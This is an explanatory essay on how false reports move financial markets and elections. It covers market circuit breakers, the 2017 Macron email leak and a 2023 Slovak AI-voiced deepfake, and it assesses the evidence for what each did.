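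The price settled about 7 percentage points above its low. If the whole rebound came from traders discovering the mistake, the post accounts for roughly 7 of the 19 points. This estimate is rough because other war news was moving the price all afternoon, and the price in the minute before the post would be a better starting point.

The post really did come from the energy secretary's account, so checking its source would have made the false claim more credible. Looking for corroboration would have helped. Argus Media's *Hormuz escort claim pushes oil futures lower* (2026) notes that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said earlier that day that the military was only starting to assess whether it could provide escorts.

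### Who pays when prices recover in minutes

As with Emulex, the losses fall on people who traded before the price recovered, and some of them never chose to.

A false headline can cause lasting losses for investors who use stop orders, which instruct a broker to sell if a price falls to a set level. Suppose the owner of a $100 share sets a stop at $97 and a false report knocks the price down to $94. The stop triggers a sale at whatever price buyers are offering, perhaps $95. When the price returns to $100, the owner has $95 instead of the share. Risk Management Magazine's *Too Fast for the Market* (2013) describes this happening to investors in sudden crashes. A fall of 1% or less, as in 2013 and 2023, would have triggered only stops set very close to the market price, but the oil price on 10 March 2026 fell far enough to trigger many.

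Traders who use borrowed money can lose in the same way. In April 2025 the traders at risk were those betting on a fall. A trader who puts up $5,000 to bet $100,000 against the index loses the whole deposit if the index rises 5%. The broker then closes the bet by buying at the high price, and the trader gets nothing back when the index drops 20 minutes later. This forced buying, known as a squeeze, also pushes the price higher. Hammer Capital's post ended with "Mother of all squeezes incoming". The account's owner denies inventing the headline but has said publicly that they traded on the swing.

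There is careful evidence that slower professional traders lose money too. *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2016) uses the 2013 tweet to study firms that leave standing offers to buy and sell shares. When news breaks, an offer at the old price becomes a bargain for whoever takes it first. The fastest firms cancel their offers in time, while the slow ones have to trade at the old price.

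Baldauf and Mollner ranked brokers on the Toronto Stock Exchange by their speed that morning, before the tweet. Just after the tweet, when standing offers were losing about two cents more than usual on each lot (normally 100 shares), the faster brokers' offers filled about 12 fewer lots a second. Then, when standing offers were earning two cents more than usual, the faster brokers filled 46 more lots a second. Overall, a faster broker gained $0.79 a second relative to slower ones, about what an average firm normally earns from standing offers.

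These are small amounts, and they cover only one kind of trader on one Canadian exchange. They fit the view of Eric Hunsader, whose firm Nanex analyses market data. He says in *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013) that such brief crashes ruin nobody but inflict many "paper cuts". Joe Fox, who founded an online brokerage, thought the hoaxer had probably cost some people millions of dollars. Neither man had added up the losses. The American futures regulator began looking for unusual trades in 28 contracts in the five minutes before and after the hack, but it was trying to find out who had profited.

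Some traders avoided the 2013 crash by waiting. Paul Sacks, who traded gold, told The Fiscal Times (*How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos*, 2013) that he withdrew all his offers as soon as the price behaved oddly. That protected him but left fewer buyers for anyone who had to sell, and the fall was probably steeper because others did the same.

The Wall Street Journal (2013) describes traders whose software checked the tweet against other verified accounts, the locations tweets were coming from and movements in the wider market, then shut itself off when it found no confirmation. On 7 April 2025, software making the same checks might well have bought, because the wider market was up 4.5% within minutes and both CNBC and Reuters had carried the headline by 10.20.

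## Automatic trading halts in the United States and China

Nasdaq halted trading in Emulex and United because someone there had reason to doubt a story. Circuit breakers are faster because they halt trading automatically when a price moves by a set amount. American exchanges now apply them to every listed share and to the market as a whole. Circuit breakers respond only to prices, so they treat a fall caused by a forged press release the same as one caused by a real bankruptcy, and a false story that moves prices too little or too slowly doesn't trigger them.

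### The crash of 6 May 2010

The present American rules date from the flash crash, when the prices themselves were the false signals. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the official inquiry, reports that a fund manager's program sold about 35,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500, between 2.32 and 2.45 p.m. Investors reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts in all, 13 times the usual amount for those minutes, while investors adding to their holdings bought only about 50,000. By 28 seconds after 2.45, standing orders to buy SPY, the main fund that tracks the S&P 500, had fallen to a quarter of their level that morning.

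At that second an automatic safeguard at CME, the Chicago futures exchange, stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to rise. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change and cancel orders, which brought back buyers. A single recovery is weak evidence that the pause worked, but the end of the big sale cannot explain it, because the fund manager's program kept selling until 2.51 as prices rose.

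The five-second pause was too short for anyone to check a news story, but traders could learn that other people were still willing to buy, which was the information they lacked that afternoon. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if important news broke.

The pause also covered only futures. Buyers of individual shares were withdrawing at about the same time, and some orders were filled at placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Between 2.40 and 3.00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2.40. The exchanges cancelled all of these trades that evening.

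### Price bands for a single share

In June 2010, weeks after the May flash crash, the SEC approved the first new rule, a five-minute halt across all American exchanges for any covered share that moved 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). This halt began only after a bad trade had happened. Its replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), prevents such trades. The SEC approved LULD on 31 May 2012, and exchanges began applying it in April 2013.

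The rule allows a share to trade only within a band around a reference price, which is the average price of its trades over the previous five minutes. To avoid frequent small changes, the system updates the reference price only when the new average differs from it by at least 1%. For shares above $3, the band extends 5% either way for the largest companies and some heavily traded funds, and 10% for everything else, according to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*. Cheaper shares have wider bands.

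The LULD Plan, the exchanges' joint body for these rules, uses the example of a large company's share at $25.00, which may trade between $23.75 and $26.25. Suppose a false report appears that the chief executive has been arrested:

1. Sellers cut their offers to $23.75, the bottom of the band. The best buyer is willing to pay only $23.40, and the system marks that bid as one that nobody may accept.
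2. A 15-second clock starts. If somebody buys everything on offer at $23.75, or the sellers withdraw, trading carries on as before.
3. If neither happens, the share's home exchange declares a five-minute pause, which applies on every market. The exchange may extend it by five minutes.
4. Trading restarts with an auction, in which the exchange collects orders and finds one price for them all. If that price is $22.00, it becomes the new reference, and the band runs from $20.90 to $23.10.

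The band therefore lets a share fall any distance as long as trading pauses on the way, and each pause gives people a little over five minutes to find out what has happened. United Airlines' steep fall in 2008 began at 10.57, at a little under $12. Under the present rules, trading would have paused almost at once, with the price down at most about 10%, and nobody could have sold at $3.00 three minutes later. But the pause would have ended at about 11.02, and Bloomberg did not carry United's denial until 11.16. Before then, sellers would have had three or four such intervals in which to notice that the article gave a share price of 97 cents.

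A gradual fall may never trigger the rule. If the $25 share loses 25 cents every minute, its price reaches $20 after 20 minutes without touching the band, because the five-minute average falls with it and is never more than about 4% above it. A false story that spreads slowly among investors could cause such a fall. The bands therefore protect best against sudden falls caused by a lack of buyers or a very fast reaction to a headline.

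Moise and Flaherty (2017), two SEC economists, found in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* that a lack of buyers is a common cause of trading pauses. They examined pauses and cancelled trades before and after price bands were introduced. Most shares that reached the edge of a band moved away within the 15 seconds allowed before a pause. After full pauses, prices tended to return to the range they had left, which would be unlikely if real news had caused the move. The largest companies had fewer pauses than under the June 2010 rule, and the rest had more. Pauses occurred among large companies on 18% of days and among smaller companies and funds every day.

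The LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found nothing in that year's trading that called for changing the widths of the daytime bands.

### Halts for the whole market

American exchanges adopted a market-wide circuit breaker in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell more than 20% in a day in October 1987. It now compares the S&P 500 with the previous day's close. A fall of 7% stops all share trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. After 3.25 p.m. a 13% fall no longer stops trading, according to Newsquawk's *US Equity Market Circuit Breakers*, which lists the levels for April 2025.

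In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, Vereckey counts one halt between 1988 and the start of 2020, then four 7% halts within ten days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

| Rule | What sets it off | Direction | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| US shares, daytime | 15 seconds at a band, usually 5% or 10% from the five-minute average | Rises and falls | Five-minute pause in that share |
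| Whole US share market | S&P 500 down 7%, 13% or 20% from the previous close | Falls only | 15 minutes, 15 minutes, rest of the day |
| S&P 500 futures, overnight | A 3.5% move within an hour | Rises and falls | Two-minute pause |
| China, 4 to 7 January 2016 | CSI 300 index 5% or 7% from the previous close | Rises and falls | 15 minutes, rest of the day |

The futures figure comes from CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which also sets a limit of 7% either way for overnight trading.

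The American market-wide rule covers only falls, so it did not apply when the false tariff headline of 7 April 2025 sent the S&P 500 up by 7% or more in ten minutes. Only individual shares that broke out of their own bands could be paused. At its low that morning the index was 4.7% below Friday's close, and a false headline that took it down another 2.3 points would have halted trading in every share in the country. People who bought during the rise lost money just as surely as the people who sold Emulex, so there is little reason in this kind of case to protect sellers but not buyers. Traders betting on a fall have to buy as prices rise, and some of them probably did that morning. This weakens the usual defence of the one-sided rule, which is that panics run downwards because borrowers have to sell as prices fall.

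Most false reports, like the hacked Associated Press tweet and the Pentagon image, move the whole market by far less than the 7% threshold. Lowering it enough to cover such cases would halt trading on many ordinary days.

### 24 August 2015

The biggest test of the bands came on a Monday morning when share prices were falling for reasons other than a single false report. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints the summary of a later study by SEC staff. E-mini futures had already dropped to their 5% overnight limit, and trading in them paused from 9.25 to 9.30. SPY opened 5.2% down, was 7.8% down by 9.35, and was back above its opening price by 9.40.

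A fall of 7.8% would have been enough to trigger a market-wide halt, but the rule uses the official S&P 500 index, which fell only 5.2%. The index is calculated from each share's price on its home exchange. By 9.35 the New York Stock Exchange, which opens some shares by hand on difficult days, had opened trading in only 38% of its companies in the index, so the index still included Friday's closing prices for the rest. Based on actual trades, the shares SPY held were down 8%.

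A circuit breaker can itself act on a false signal. Here the error kept the market open, which may have done no harm because SPY recovered within minutes. A halt beginning near the low would have protected anyone about to sell at that price, but it would also have kept buyers out for 15 minutes. An error in the other direction could have halted trading when prices had not fallen far enough to require it.

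The rule for single shares produced 1,278 pauses that day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds whose own shares trade on an exchange, and 220 were in everything else. The affected products averaged more than three pauses each, while 80% of all exchange-traded products had none.

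Funds are vulnerable because their prices depend on what they hold. Dealers normally buy a fund's shares when they fall below the value of its holdings, but nearly half of those holdings had not started trading in New York at the open. These delays cannot fully explain the disruption, because a large fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 also swung violently even though every Nasdaq share opened on time. The amount of stock that traders were openly offering to buy or sell was more than 90% below normal for funds and more than 70% below normal for the largest companies.

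The bands were less effective for some of the largest companies. Six of the 41 biggest fell more than 20% below Friday's close soon after they opened, and trading paused in only one of them. At that time, bands were wider during the first 15 minutes of trading. They are also set from the opening price, so any overnight loss came on top of the fall the bands allowed. In the other five stocks, investors with stop orders would have sold near the bottom.

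### China's four days

China had a far worse experience with a market-wide circuit breaker. The CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, fell 45% between June and August 2015, and the regulator introduced the breaker hoping to calm investors. From 1 January 2016, a 5% move in the index in either direction would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would stop it for the rest of the day.

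On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5% at 1.12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and by 1.33 the index had lost 7% and the market closed. On 7 January the 5% halt came at 9.42 a.m., 12 minutes after the open, and the 7% halt at 9.58, about a minute after trading resumed. Investors could trade for roughly 13 minutes that day. The regulator suspended the rule from 8 January, by which time the market had lost more than 10%.

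The halts on 4 and 7 January had the same flaw. During the 15 minutes, the authorities gave investors no new information, and there was no report that a chief executive could deny. Shareholders did learn that if the market fell another two percentage points, they would be unable to sell until the next day.

### The magnet effect

Economists call this pull towards the threshold the magnet effect, which Avanidhar Subrahmanyam proposed in 1994. For example, a pension fund that has to raise cash by the evening would normally sell in small amounts through the afternoon, to avoid pushing the price down. If the index were down 6% and a 7% fall would close the market, the fund would sell everything at once. If other sellers did the same, together they would cause the closure they feared.

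Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, show that the effect can arise even when nobody needs cash. A halt prevents investors from adjusting their holdings as news arrives, which makes shares riskier to hold through it. Some investors therefore want to own fewer shares before a halt begins, and others will buy those shares only at a lower price. The lower price brings the halt closer, which gives everyone still holding shares a stronger reason to sell. In the model, share prices are generally lower with a breaker than in the same market without one, and price swings grow rapidly as the market nears the threshold.

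The same researchers then studied trading in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020, measuring at each moment how far the market was from the nearest threshold. As the market approached the threshold, prices became more volatile, large falls became more likely relative to large rises, and trading volume increased. Volatility rose faster close to the threshold. The model predicts all of these patterns. This evidence is suggestive, but a market that has fallen 6% has done so because something has gone badly wrong, and it would probably be volatile under any rules.

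China's circuit breaker allows a sharper comparison because it was in force for only four days. In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues used minute-by-minute prices of CSI 300 futures from those four days and the last ten trading days of 2015. On days when trading halted, they left out everything after the first halt. They counted jumps, meaning price moves too sudden to be part of the ordinary fluctuation of the previous hour.

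| | Ten days without the breaker | Four days with it |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes observed | 2,700 | 624 |
| Minutes with a jump | 13 (0.48%) | 10 (1.60%) |
| Average size of a jump | 0.08% | 0.21% |

At the earlier rate, the 624 minutes would have contained three jumps. Within the four days, jumps also became more likely as the index approached the 5% threshold. Jian and colleagues found no such pattern in an earlier period, when a fall of similar size happened with no breaker in force.

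In their other two tests, closeness to the threshold did not make a further fall more likely in any given minute or raise ordinary volatility. Chen and colleagues did find higher volatility in the American data, so the two studies support the magnet effect in different forms. The Chinese result rests on ten jumps in a single frightening week, and the comparison period has only one large fall, so the data are too limited for a precise estimate. But the mechanism is plausible, the effect has the expected sign, and China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart in January 2016, while the American thresholds are six and seven points apart.

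### When a halt helps

Other research supports circuit breakers. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, model a market in which traders sell only because they fear there will be no buyers later, much as depositors run on a bank. In this model, a well-chosen breaker stops the run by curbing excessive selling. The paper favours a breaker that is strictest when a run would do the most damage, rather than one that uses the same percentage limit every day.

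In both models, people sell early because they fear they won't be able to sell later. The models differ on whether people fear other sellers, in which case a halt can help, or the halt itself, in which case it makes the selling worse. A false report can start either kind of selling. Holders who believe the report sell because of it, and then others sell because the price is falling.

The four American halts of March 2020 provide some evidence about which effect is larger. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses tick-by-tick data and a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in affected trading with the change in a comparison group. When trading reopened, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider, but volume also rose and buyers returned to the shares that had fallen most. The paper concludes that the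 halts helped on balance. Hui Chen, the first author of the critical model, told Vereckey that he saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning before those halts and that it would probably have been fine without them. Both judgements can be true, because a halt can improve trading after it ends and still have been unnecessary.

Hautsch and Horvath also report mixed results from their study of Nasdaq's pauses in single shares after 2010. Using order-book data and a similar comparison, they found that pauses interrupted runs of prices in one direction and helped traders work out what a share was worth. But volatility and trading costs were higher afterwards, so the pauses did not calm the market.

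Halts create a different problem when the news is true. In *Breaking news*, Winkelmann and Yao (2026) examined halts in E-mini futures that immediately followed official economic releases. They used the movement of related factors to estimate how far each release should have moved the price, then compared this with the total change from before the news until trading had settled. Prices systematically differed from the estimate, usually by overshooting it. Because the news was genuine and public, traders had little more to learn by waiting, and the halt kept them from agreeing on a new price.

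This fits the rule that waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulates an exception, in which a halt works even though traders learn nothing. Its artificial traders send mistaken orders for a limited period, which keeps running during the halt, so fewer mistaken orders are left when the market reopens. A halt works similarly on false news if a denial is on its way. If nobody can deny the story, traders come back after five minutes believing the same thing as before.

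Chen advises regulators to set wider thresholds in markets that are normally more volatile, and to look for direct signs that trading has broken down rather than rely on price alone. This would help when buyers are missing, but it would not identify a convincing lie, because trading based on one can be orderly.

### Cancelling trades afterwards

Exchanges can also cancel trades after they happen. On 6 May 2010 they set the cutoff at prices 60% away from those at 2.40 p.m. For a share priced at $40 at that time, the lower cutoff would have been $16. Someone who sold at $15.90 would have got the shares back, while a sale at $16.10 would have stood, leaving the seller with an uncompensated loss of $23.90 a share from the 2.40 p.m. price.

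Cancelling trades can also hurt buyers, including those who bought when a falling market needed buyers. Suppose a trader bought 1,000 of these shares at $15 and sold them at $38 a few minutes later, for a profit of $23,000. If the exchanges cancel the purchase but not the sale, the trader has sold 1,000 shares without owning any. They must then buy 1,000 shares to complete the sale, and if the price is now $39, they lose $1,000. Cancelling the sale as well would only pass the problem to the buyer at $38, who also did nothing wrong.

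If everyone knows that trades at $16 or less will be cancelled, a bargain hunter will bid $16.01, and the panicking seller does slightly better. When the cutoff is unknown, a cautious buyer has good reason to avoid any price that looks too low, just when sellers need buyers most. After the crash, CME Group asked for uniform standards, set in advance, for cancelling trades or adjusting their prices. An adjustment keeps the trade but moves it to a more reasonable price, so the buyer in the example would still have shares to deliver.

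A price band does the same job before the trade, and a buyer inside the band has less reason to fear a cancellation. In a 2026 letter, the exchanges say the LULD Plan has reduced the harm from sudden price moves and erroneous trades. Moise and Flaherty's figures give this claim only limited support. Cancelled trades fell in the first phase of the bands but rose in the second, and overall they were no less common than under the June 2010 rule. The data include every cancelled trade, whatever the reason, so an improvement in the extreme cases may not be visible.

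The exchanges' cancellation rules cover "clearly erroneous" trades, where the price is plainly wrong compared with the market. They were never meant for people who sold on false news. Emulex holders who sold at $50 intended to sell and got the market price at that moment. To undo those sales, an exchange would have to decide which sellers had believed the forgery and which had sold for other reasons.

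### Trading through the night

The hours in which these rules apply are changing. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports that major American exchanges are opening from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., starting on 6 December 2026, mainly for investors overseas. Overnight trading already existed on private venues but made up only 0.8% of all trading in the second quarter of 2026. With so few orders, a single large sale can move a price sharply.

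The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets out fixed price bands for overnight trading, in place of bands based on the five-minute average used during the day. The lower band is 20% below the lower of two prices, the official close and the last sale at 7.45 p.m., and the upper band is 20% above the higher. A share that closed at $25 and last sold at $26 could trade overnight between $20.00 and $31.20. During the day, a $25 average would limit it to between $23.75 and $26.25.

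Low-priced shares can move by a larger percentage, because the band must extend at least $3 on each side if the share closed at $1 or more. A $4 share can therefore fall to $1, and a $2 share has no lower limit.

Trading will not pause automatically when a share's price reaches a band at night. Traders may keep buying and selling at $20 unless the share's home exchange orders a halt, which it can do if it thinks one necessary, for example when orders keep arriving outside the band. The halt lasts for the rest of the night. The SEC reasons that trading should resume in a later session, when there are likely to be more buyers and sellers. This may be the better design for dealing with a false report, provided that somebody orders the halt. At 2 a.m. in New York it is mid-afternoon in Tokyo, and the people at an American company who could deny a story are probably asleep, so a five-minute pause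 would probably end before they could respond.

The bands end at 4 a.m. because many companies publish results and other important news before the market opens, and the exchanges want prices to respond freely. Prices could respond just as freely to a forged announcement released at 4.05.

Trades can still be cancelled overnight, at least on NYSE Arca, one of the exchanges extending its hours. PolicyRisk's *NYSE Arca Launches Overnight Trading Hours* notes that the exchange's reviews of clearly erroneous trades will cover the new session. The SEC calls the overnight bands a first step, and the exchanges will collect evidence on how they work before proposing permanent ones.

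## Late releases before a vote: France in 2017 and Slovakia in 2023

An exchange can sometimes cancel a trade, but a vote is final, so a correction has to reach voters before they cast their ballots. Many countries impose a silence period before polling, which can make this harder by restricting the people who would normally answer a late accusation.

The French rule is Article L49 of the electoral code. La Vie communale's *La propagande électorale* explains how it applied in March 2026. From midnight at the start of Saturday, the day before the vote, nobody could hand out leaflets, send campaign messages electronically, telephone voters in bulk or hold a campaign meeting. A campaign website may stay online, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, but the ban covers new messages. The media also may not publish or discuss opinion polls on the last two days.

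Another French rule forbids candidates to start a new controversy when their opponents no longer have time to reply. That deals with the obvious abuse of a silence period, but it applies only to candidates.

### The Macron files

The second round of France's 2017 presidential election, on Sunday 7 May, was between Emmanuel Macron, a centrist, and Marine Le Pen, the leader of the far-right National Front. The election silence lasted 44 hours, from midnight on Friday until the last polls closed at 8 p.m. on Sunday. On the Friday evening, somebody published 15 gigabytes of files, most of them from the email accounts of at least five of Macron's colleagues. Hackers had been sending campaign staff to fake sign-in pages for months. Nothing suggests that AI played a part.

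Jeangène Vilmer (2019) reconstructed the evening in *The "Macron Leaks" Operation*. Links to the files appeared on a file-sharing site at 7.59 p.m. At 8.49 Jack Posobiec, an American pro-Trump activist, posted them on Twitter with the hashtag #MacronLeaks, and at 9.31 WikiLeaks shared them with a much larger international audience. Macron's team alerted the broadcasting regulator at 10.00. At 11.30 the regulator emailed television and radio stations, asking them not to repeat election information from online platforms. The campaign issued a statement at 11.56, nearly four hours after the first links appeared and four minutes before it had to stop making public statements.

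The statement said that the people circulating the files had mixed authentic documents with many fakes. A journalist who spent a year on the files estimated that about 80% were genuine. The hackers had apparently doctored some of the others, including a message implying that Macron used cocaine. But campaign staff had made some of the fakes themselves, including an email copied to a fictional CIA agent from a French spy comedy. They had answered the phishing emails with invented accounts and documents to waste the hackers' time.

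One of Macron's colleagues later said that the obvious fakes had helped the team pass off real emails as forgeries, including one about laying off staff after the election. The campaign's correction was therefore partly false too, because it attributed all the fakes to other people. It also let the campaign disown genuine documents that voters had no time to check.

Responsibility for the operation is only partly established. The French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025) states that Russian military intelligence used the hacking group APT28 to try to destabilise the 2017 elections. The document does not identify who published the files, and the accounts that first promoted them were mostly American.

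### The electoral commission's request

On Saturday the temporary commission that France sets up to supervise each presidential campaign asked the media not to report what was in the files. JURIST's *France Election Commission warns media against reporting on hacked data* (2017) reports that it also asked citizens not to share them. The commission added that publishing the material could be a criminal offence. It had already referred the leak to the Paris prosecutor. According to JURIST, Macron could not speak about the hack until the election was over.

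Most established news organisations agreed to wait. *Le Monde* told its readers that the timing was clearly meant to disrupt the vote, and that it would publish any revelations once it had investigated them.

Fifteen gigabytes is far more than a newsroom can check in 44 hours, and the Media Manipulation Casebook's *#MacronLeaks* argues that the people behind the leak exploited this by releasing everything at once. A newspaper that waited until Monday would avoid influencing Sunday's vote with what might be a forgery, but it would also keep a genuine scandal from voters until after they had voted. Journalists who went through the files after the election found nothing illegal, so waiting did voters very little harm. *Le Monde* could not have known that on Saturday, and if the emails had contained proof of a serious crime, waiting would have done permanent harm.

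### Why the leak had little visible effect

Macron won with 66.1% of the vote. IBTimes UK's *'Guilt by volume'* (2017) reported before the vote that polls gave him more than 60%. At 60%, one in six of his supporters would have had to switch to Le Pen for her to tie. Jeangène Vilmer concludes that the leak did not significantly influence voters. That is very probably right about the outcome, but the result is much weaker evidence on whether the leak moved the vote by a point or two, because nobody would notice a shift of that size in a 32-point win.

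Several things worked against the leak:

- **Warning.** France's cybersecurity agency had been alerting the parties since the summer of 2016, and Macron's team publicised each attempt to hack it. Two days before the leak, forged papers about a secret account in the Bahamas had circulated during the last televised debate, and reporters quickly exposed them.
- **Time.** The files came out so late that few people could read them. WikiLeaks' founder, Julian Assange, said afterwards that they had come too late to affect the election.
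- **Language.** The first posts were in English and came from American accounts. By Saturday morning most of the leading tweets were in French, and the conversation had become more critical of the leak.
- **Content.** The genuine emails were dull, and some of the fakes were absurd.

The hashtag appeared in almost half a million tweets within a day, but that count includes tweets mocking the leak. One of the campaign's lawyers called it a huge event among Parisians addicted to Twitter and doubted that anyone else had noticed.

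Jeangène Vilmer relies on Macron's staff for much of his account of what happened inside the campaign, and they had good reason to describe their own defence as clever. The leak would probably have failed without it, because Macron had a wide lead and the emails were dull.

### The Slovak recording

Slovakia elected a parliament on Saturday 30 September 2023. The main rivals were Smer, led by the former prime minister Robert Fico, who promised to end military aid to Ukraine, and Progressive Slovakia, a pro-European party led by Michal Šimečka. Two days before the vote, a short video of an invented conversation, with voices made by AI, began to circulate. It showed still photographs of Šimečka and Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist at the newspaper *Denník N*, while voices like theirs discussed buying votes in Roma settlements and how to pay Tódová without anyone calling it a bribe.

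A 48-hour moratorium had just begun. As IPI, a press freedom organisation, describes the rule, the media could not report on the election during those two days and politicians could not comment on it publicly. IPI's reconstruction, made with the German newspaper *taz*, gives these times for Thursday 28 September:

- **10.04 a.m.** Somebody creates the video file, according to its metadata.
- **12.05 p.m.** Štefan Harabin, a pro-Kremlin former justice minister, posts it on the messaging service Telegram, forwarding it from an account whose owner nobody has identified.
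- **3.05 p.m.** Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posts it on Facebook, where it finds its largest audience.
- **About 3.20 p.m.** A Facebook user sends Tódová the link.
- **3.58 p.m.** *Denník N* announces that the video is a hoax.
- **4.41 p.m.** The police warn of manipulated recordings connected with the election.
- **9.51 p.m.** The news agency AFP, which checks facts for Facebook in Slovakia, publishes its analysis.

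*Denník N* was able to respond less than 40 minutes after Tódová heard the clip because she knew she had never said those things. Šimečka called the clip "colossal, blatant stupidity". AFP took six hours to respond. Its fact-checker, Robert Barca, told Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, that he knew of no affordable and reliable way to detect AI-generated audio. He consulted outside experts and pointed to passages with unnatural intonation.

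Barca put the clip's total views at more than 100,000, including about 50,000 from Marček's posts, 30,000 from a single Instagram post and some 13,000 from Harabin's Telegram channel. A researcher at Gerulata Technologies, a Slovak company that tracks disinformation, said in The Times' *Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?* (2023) that hundreds of thousands of people had heard it. Either figure could be right, since a count of views on public posts misses private messages and the chain emails that also carried the clip.

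Facebook labelled the video as false after AFP's analysis, but Marček's post was still up in November. Facebook's owner, Meta, then had a rule against manipulated media that applied to video altered to make a person seem to say words they had never said. This clip had fake sound over two photographs, so the rule did not require Facebook to remove it. Slovakia's media regulator also contacted the platforms, and some blocked or deleted copies, but Telegram left the video up.

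### Did it swing the election?

Exit polls put Progressive Slovakia several points ahead, but Smer won with 22.9% of the vote, against just under 18% for Progressive Slovakia. The reversal came two days after the fake appeared, which led some people to suggest that a deepfake had decided a national election for the first time.

The exit polls are poor evidence for this. Pollsters question people who have just voted, so anyone the clip had won over to Smer would have appeared in the exit poll as a Smer voter. The clip could explain the gap between the poll and the count only if it had made Smer's voters less willing to answer, or to answer truthfully. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, give the simpler explanation that many of Fico's supporters distrusted pollsters and refused to talk to them. Tomáš Valášek, a vice-president of the losing party, told The Times the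 same thing.

Forecasts made before the vote are a better comparison. On the eve of the election, Russian state television reported predictions of 18% to 25% for Smer and 15% to 20% for Progressive Slovakia, according to IPI's transcript. Both results fell inside those ranges. The broadcaster favoured Fico, but it quoted *The Guardian* as saying that most analysts expected his party to win narrowly.

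Smer finished about five points ahead of Progressive Slovakia, or roughly 150,000 of about three million votes. To produce that lead, the clip would have had to move 75,000 people directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer. That is three quarters of the views AFP counted, even if every view came from a different person. If 300,000 people heard the clip, one in four would have had to switch. The clip also spread particularly in Telegram channels that already supported Fico.

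Valášek said his party's analysis suggested it had done better than its rivals among voters who decided in the last days. Outsiders cannot check this because the party has not published the figures. But Valášek declined to blame the forgery for the loss, which a losing party would normally be glad to do.

That analysis covers people who changed their minds, so the clip could still have persuaded Fico's existing supporters to turn out, which Veronika Hincová Frankovská of the Slovak fact-checking group Demagog thought possible. Afifi, in *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, asserts that AI-generated misinformation played a key role in galvanising disenchanted voters, but describes the paper's analysis as speculative and hypothetical because data were scarce. Mobilisation also needs more people than persuasion, because a voter who switches parties changes the gap between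 the two by two votes, while an extra supporter who turns out changes it by one. To decide the result, the clip would have had to bring out about 150,000 extra Smer voters.

De Nadal and Jančárik argue that the clip reached people who were ready to believe it, and they do not claim that it had no effect. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and more than half believed stories about election manipulation. Politicians also shared the clip, which gave it more credibility than an anonymous post would have had. A small effect is therefore quite possible. In a proportional system, this can move a seat or two or lift a minor party over the 5% threshold, and the evidence is too coarse to detect such a change. But the clip very probably did not decide which party came first.

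### Why a forger waits

The French files and the Slovak clip both appeared just before a vote. *When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2017) models why someone with a false story would release it then.

In the model, a candidate's opponents may come across damaging material at a random point in the campaign. They know whether it is real or fake, but voters do not. They can publish it immediately, later or never. After publication, journalists and others examine it, and voters gradually learn more until election day. The opponents want voters to believe the charge on that day.

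Scrutiny tends to help people whose material is real and to harm people whose material is fake. The rest follows in steps:

1. Suppose voters believed early and late charges equally. A forger would then always publish at the last moment, to escape scrutiny, while people with real material would publish as soon as they found it.
2. Voters would notice that late charges were more often fake, and would believe them less.
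3. A forger could then gain by publishing somewhat earlier, in order to look honest.
4. Some forgers would do so, until the credibility gained by publishing earlier exactly matched the added risk of exposure.

In that equilibrium, a forger does equally well by publishing at any time in the last part of the campaign or not publishing at all. Fakes still come out later than real scandals on average, because if both came out at the same times, publishing early would earn no extra trust and no forger would accept the scrutiny it brings.

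Gratton and colleagues also give a version with exact numbers, in which scrutiny exposes a fake at a constant rate, λ, and never discredits a real charge. Write m(t) for the belief that voters attach to a charge when it appears at time t, and T for election day. The forger is indifferent when:

m(t) × e^(−λ(T−t)) ÷ [m(t) + (1 − m(t)) × e^(−λ(T−t))] = m(T)

The term e^(−λ(T−t)) is the chance that a fake published at t survives until the vote. The left side is that chance multiplied by how strongly voters believe a charge that has survived. The right side is how strongly they believe a charge that appears on election day.

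As an invented example, suppose that each week of scrutiny exposes half of the remaining fakes, and that voters give a charge published on election day a 20% chance of being true.

| Published | Belief when it appears | Chance a fake survives | Belief if it survives | Forger's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before the vote | 50% | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| One week before | 25% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
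| On election day | 20% | 100% | 20% | 20% |

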